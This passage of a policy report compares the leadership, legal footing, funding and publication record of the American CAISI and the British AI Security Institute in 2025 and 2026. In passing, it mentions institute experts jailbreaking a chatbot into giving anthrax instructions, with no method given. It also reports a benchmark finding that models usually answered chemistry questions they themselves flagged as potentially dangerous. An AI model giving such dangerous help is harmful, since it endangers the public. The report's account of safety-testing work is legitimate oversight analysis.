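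Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. No report has identified an altered result, but the halt to publication is itself an example of suppression, whatever the motive. The halt also makes alteration harder to detect, because outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

In February 2025, the month Elizabeth Kelly left, the institute announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Scale later released a benchmark from the partnership, at a time when CAISSI was not issuing its own reports. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications. The government had chosen the subject. Scale ran about 30 models on the benchmark and found that they usually answered even when they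 identified a question as potentially dangerous.

### What the changes of head caused

Most of the damage to CAISI's public role happened while it had a permanent director. Fall was director when Commerce took down the web page, Trump gave classified testing to other agencies, and officials stopped publication, so a vacancy cannot explain any of these. Had Burns stayed, he would have faced the same orders with less standing at the White House than Fall had.

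The vacancy may have contributed to what happened in the autumn. A permanent director might have objected to losing three senior colleagues, whereas Raman was responsible for all of NIST. But Lutnick's reported invitation to the White House came three months before Fall resigned, so the vacancy at most made an existing plan easier to carry out. The office has also lost staff, according to ABC News, though nobody has published a number or connected the departures to the changes in leadership.

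Burns's removal is the clearest case in which choosing the head was itself a political act. Its effect on the work is hard to measure because Burns did almost no work in the job.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with four co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat. The bill, H.R. 9363, would write the office inside NIST into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee then replaced the bill's original text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

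Under this text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, acting through the head of NIST. The Secretary would have to ensure that the director is qualified, but the Senate would have no vote. The director would have no fixed term, and the text sets no limits on the Secretary's reasons for dismissal. The centre would measure risks to national and economic security, make voluntary testing agreements with companies, and evaluate American and foreign models, but it would have no power to regulate.

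The director would gain the right to take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convenes, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office. Fall had no such right in June. The director "may" publish an evaluation when he or she thinks it appropriate, but would not have to. Information that companies supply would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the director could release it only with their consent. This protects voluntary testing but gives companies some control over what the public learns about their models.

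The bill would let the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The section would expire five years after enactment.

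Transformer argued that codification would help to insulate the office from political influence. The events of 2026 are a good test of that claim.

| Event in 2026 | What the bill provides | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| April: Burns's removal | No limit on dismissal | No |
| May: removal of the web page on agreements | A process for making agreements, but no duty to publish them | No |
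| 2 June: classified testing goes to other agencies | Power to run classified tests, but no exclusive right to do so | No, though the director could have claimed a part in any interagency talks |
| June: halt to publication | Publication at the director's discretion | Only if the director resisted and kept the job |
| June: others decide on Mythos and Fable | A place in White House processes | Probably not, though Fall would have had a stronger claim to a hearing |
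| July: Fall's resignation | Nothing | No |
| From July: no permanent director | A three-month deadline for the first appointment only | No |
| Autumn: new name | A name fixed in statute | Yes, at least officially |
| Autumn: reporting to the White House | A centre inside NIST, with a direct line to the White House | It would have complicated a formal transfer, but not informal reporting |

The bill leaves decisions about publication to the director, so a director could reply that Cairncross had no authority to halt it. But the Secretary could then immediately dismiss the director and appoint someone more willing, so this discretion is worth little without some job security.

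The bill would best protect the office against the executive abolishing it, which nobody attempted in 2026. It does much less about who controls the office day to day. A fixed term for directors, a deadline for filling every vacancy and a duty to publish unclassified results would each address something that went wrong. A smaller step would be to require the Secretary to tell Congress whenever a director leaves or the centre withholds an evaluation. The bill already requires an annual report to two committees, but the report need not cover departures or withheld evaluations.

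The committee did not discuss such changes as formal amendments. It approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, and the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists three additions, covering standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research. Most of the argument was about money. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A House procedural rule had kept the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 experts.

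### Rival proposals and the bill's prospects

Obernolte has a more ambitious plan with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. FedScoop reported that their draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would move the office out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and the office would license independent organisations to audit AI models. The Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would override many state AI laws.

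Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would have the director of NIST establish the centre if funds are available. Its text, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, lists the "safety" of AI systems among the centre's purposes. Lutnick had removed that word from the office's name. Some members of the science committee have discussed moving the office to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with finding fault in American products. A move would change which cabinet secretary picks the director but would not make the director harder to dismiss.

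None of these proposals has become law. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker run by a physics organisation, lists no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee vote. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

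## The British institute through three prime ministers, 2024 to 2026

Parliament has not written the British institute into law either. Between July 2024 and August 2026, the institute kept operating through two changes of prime minister, two changes of director, a change of name and the break-up of its parent department. It grew for most of that time.

Only one of the two changes of prime minister brought a new party to power. Keir Starmer's Labour Party defeated Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer by late July 2026, is also from Labour. The British institute has therefore been through one change of governing party, the same number as the American institute.

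| Director | In post | Came from | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | 2023 to August 2025 | The Prime Minister's private office | A more senior post in DSIT |
| Adam Beaumont (interim) | September 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Since August 2026 | A part-time advisory post in DSIT | Still in post |

### From Ilott to Beaumont

Ilott, a career official, stayed for more than a year after the election. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025. This made him responsible for both the institute and "AI opportunities". The next director would report to someone who knew the job well but also had a duty to get more out of the technology.

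Beaumont came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he had been Chief AI Officer. The institute confirmed his appointment only after a journalist asked about it, a month after he had started, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Nobody reported a competition for the post. Interim directors are commonly appointed without one, but Beaumont stayed for about 11 months and did the work of a permanent director. In spring 2026 he was chairing the panel to choose the institute's head of talent and operations.

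### The June 2026 competition

In June 2026 DSIT advertised for a director and a Chief Research Officer, who would share the leadership. The terms below come from the AI Security Institute's two advertisements, *Director AISI* and *Chief Research Officer*.

| | Director | Chief Research Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | £100,000 to £162,500 | £230,000 to £240,000 |
| Leads on | Policy, national security and operations | Scientific direction, technical capability and research impact |
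| Expected time in post | Three years | One year |
| Distinctive requirement | A record of leading a complex, high-profile organisation | A significant body of research on frontier AI |
| Nationality | British, Irish, Commonwealth and some European nationals | A wide range, subject to approval |

DSIT promised to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. Applicants sent a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words, which officials compared with the published criteria. Shortlisted candidates then had a "fireside chat", a take-home task and an exercise with staff. The panel used the results to help choose questions for the final interview, not to eliminate candidates. Applicants who thought the process unfair could complain to the department and then to the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment. People who wanted to run CAISI in 2026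 had no comparable application or complaints process.

Candidates for director needed either a strong understanding of AI and its security risks or a proven ability to learn such things quickly, so they did not have to be technical experts. DSIT also wanted someone used to "holding difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it", but the advertisement offered no protection to a director who did so. The three years in post were "an expectation only" and bound neither the director nor the department. The job in the American bill has no fixed term either, although a British director does have a civil servant's employment rights.

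The two leaders were to be equals, jointly responsible for strategy, delivery and reputation, but the lowest salary for the research post was £67,500 above the highest for the director. DSIT evidently thought it could find a good administrator at normal civil service rates but not a leading AI scientist.

Neither the government nor the institute appears to have announced a Chief Research Officer. In late November 2026 the institute published a letter to Burnham from "AISI's Directors", named as Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnikell is the Chief Strategy Officer. A Chief Research Officer who co-led the institute as an equal would probably have signed the letter too, so the post may be vacant, or the institute may have dropped the plan.

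### Did de Zoete win it?

The institute named de Zoete as director in August, about two months after the advertisement. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported the appointment without mentioning the competition, and no official statement seems to connect the two. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he led the work of setting up the institute and was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the Seoul AI summit. Given that experience and the timing, he probably won the competition. But the government changed and DSIT broke up while it was under way, and either event could have given ministers a reason to abandon it and choose someone themselves.

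His previous appointment is a reason for caution. He had joined DSIT in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, a civil service post. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, asked whether the department had advertised the job or considered anyone else. DSIT replied only that the appointment had followed the rules.

De Zoete has a longer party-political record than any recent head of the American office. He was a special adviser, or political aide, to the Conservative education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013. He then became digital director of Vote Leave, the main campaign for Brexit, and was Sunak's adviser on AI from 2023 to 2024. But a Labour government appointed him, so the job can hardly have been a reward for party loyalty. Josh Simons, a Labour MP and former minister, publicly welcomed his return in March.

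De Zoete's investments could create a conflict of interest, as he has described himself as an angel investor in more than a hundred start-ups. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed in 2023 to sell holdings of his own, but the government has not announced that de Zoete will sell any. De Zoete may have made private arrangements, though, and few start-ups build the kind of models the institute tests.

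### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The main changes moved science to the business department and digital services to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute and for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

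In late November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, but this looks like an outdated footer. The Cabinet Office has since made announcements about the institute's leaders and answered press questions on its behalf.

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to direct the government's overall AI strategy. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott became head of the Taskforce in August. It is unclear whether he still oversees the institute.

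The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the institute had not confirmed the meeting until that week, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute had changed its director and moved to another department in the meantime, and this reorganisation may explain the delay. A two-month wait is a small failure, but it matters because ministers' accountability to Parliament is one of the few outside checks on a body with no statutory basis.

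Britain and the United States both moved their institutes closer to the head of government in 2026. Burnham's government published the British change when it happened, while the American change became known through anonymous sources. Neither country's legislature had to approve the move.

### Jade Leung's two jobs

A year earlier, in August 2025, Starmer had already linked the institute to the Prime Minister's office by making Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, his adviser on AI. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she had previously led OpenAI's governance work and that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left for personal reasons. She divided her time between the two jobs and reported directly to both Starmer and the Technology Secretary.

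The announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), put much of its emphasis on economic growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later credited Leung with setting up AI Growth Zones across the country and securing an AI deal with Ukraine. For 13 months, one of the people responsible for finding faults in AI systems was also helping the government promote AI. No report suggests she softened a finding, but an American official in the same position would have attracted the criticism that the American office now faces over its ties to the White House.

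Sean Cairncross and other American officials told the testers to stop publishing, whereas Leung could take the testers' findings directly to the Prime Minister. Transformer counted her access among the reasons the British institute has more influence across government than CAISI. But no law would have prevented a prime minister from using the same connection to discourage an awkward result.

Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Like Ilott, she remained one of the government's AI advisers after leaving her post.

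### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. Its mandate changed less than its name. Ilott was director before and after, so this policy decision did not require a change of head. The same was true in Washington four months later.

Beaumont's arrival reinforced the impression of a new direction. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described it as a step toward security and defence "and away from safety". The June 2026 advertisement supports the first part of that description, since it made relations with the national security community one of the director's main duties. The second part fits the institute's work less well. In 2026 the institute was still studying alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended), control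 (how to oversee systems that may not) and AI's influence on people's opinions. By June its Alignment Project had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams. The institute's old name also still appeared in the title of a spring 2026 advertisement, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*.

### Hiring and keeping specialists

The Civil Service Commission, which normally enforces open competition, allowed the institute to recruit some of its scientists without it. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 the institute told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT also argued that the work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills needed.

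The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, "Class Approvals". The Commission approves a small group of appointments together, rather than considering each person separately, if they meet conditions on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still have several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reports regularly on how it uses the approvals, and the Commission monitors whether it meets the conditions. After a pilot, the Commission increased the department's allowance and offered the same approach to other organisations.

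These are reasonable safeguards against hiring friends or political allies. However, the Commission was describing its own scheme, and it did not say how many people the institute had hired this way. It publishes approved exceptions only for the senior grades, Pay Band 2 and above, so outsiders cannot see most of the others. The exceptions also give departments specialist skills "for a fixed period", so some turnover is intended.

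The institute grew from 24 researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. Its total headcount is less certain, because the spring 2026 advertisement gave around 250 staff and the June one about 200. A loss of 50 people in two months would probably have attracted attention, so the difference more likely comes from who was counted, such as whether people on secondment were included.

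The institute does not appear to publish a turnover rate, so only individual cases are available. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons to start a nonprofit in California. He called it his favourite job to date, thought bureaucratic friction had in many ways decreased, and planned to continue as an adviser. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy with the executive team for two years, left to run a foundation that October, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. Burnikell, by contrast, had been there since the taskforce, where he was head of safety, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. None of the departures had a reported political cause, but the institute lost its interim director, chief scientist and full-time chief technology officer within a few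 months.

### Money and staff compared

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. This is larger than the American budget, but how many times larger depends on how one counts CAISI's two-year loan of $10 million.

| American funds counted for 2026 | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only | $10 million | 8.8 |
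| Appropriation and half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| Appropriation and the whole loan | $20 million | 4.4 |

The middle row is the best for comparison because it shows what each body can spend in one year. It also matches Transformer's estimate of "almost six times". Ratios of around eight to one probably leave out the loan. Excluding it is defensible when judging how much each government has permanently committed, but it understates what CAISI could do in 2026. None of the rows includes computing power. The British institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers.

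Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, its American counterpart. If the British institute had 200 staff, as the June figure suggests, CAISI had fewer than about 67. The British institute therefore has up to twice as much money per employee as CAISI, which helps to explain how it can offer a scientist £230,000.

### Access to models and published work

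None of this guarantees access to the models, which still depends on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Companies cooperated under Ilott and Beaumont, but in September 2026, a month after de Zoete's appointment, Anthropic declined to submit its new model, Mythos 5.1. The technology journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release.

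Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the American government review new models before the British institute tested them. It made the request because both are American companies, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan then said that the institute would keep its early access.

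The change of director is an unlikely cause. De Zoete was already in charge when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and OpenAI had let the institute test the model before release, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The later obstacle came from Washington, so no choice of director could have prevented it, though a better-connected one might have got it removed sooner.

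The institute has kept publishing through every handover. In May 2026, under an interim director, four of its experts tricked a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax while a reporter watched, as described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. No minister is known to have stopped the institute from publishing its work, though the public might not have heard if one had done so quietly.

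### Rules, money, support and luck

Appointment rules explain part of this record, most clearly why Ilott stayed in his job in 2024. As a career official, he had no reason to resign when Sunak lost. But de Zoete's post as Sunak's AI adviser was also formally a civil service position, and he left it that July. A job's legal category evidently matters less when the job is to advise one particular leader.

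The rules had less influence on who became director. Of the three directors, only de Zoete arrived after an open competition, and it is not certain that he won it. The rules also did not stop Burnham from moving the whole institute, and would not stop a minister from ordering it to publish less.

Money did more for the staff, because it paid for the growth and for salaries that some scientists would accept. The institute still needed the Commission's exceptions to hire them quickly. But the budget is a political decision, so support from both main parties probably matters most. Sunak founded the institute, Starmer kept it and took his AI adviser from its leadership, and Burnham brought it into the Cabinet Office and gave the AI minister a seat in Cabinet. No British prime minister has yet come to office wanting to undo a predecessor's AI policy, as Trump did in January 2025.

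The institute was also lucky. Ilott's promotion kept him in charge of it from a more senior post, GCHQ could spare a senior official for most of a year, and the White House lifted its hold on American models within weeks. A longer hold would have left a well-funded institute with much less to test, regardless of who its director was or how he was appointed.
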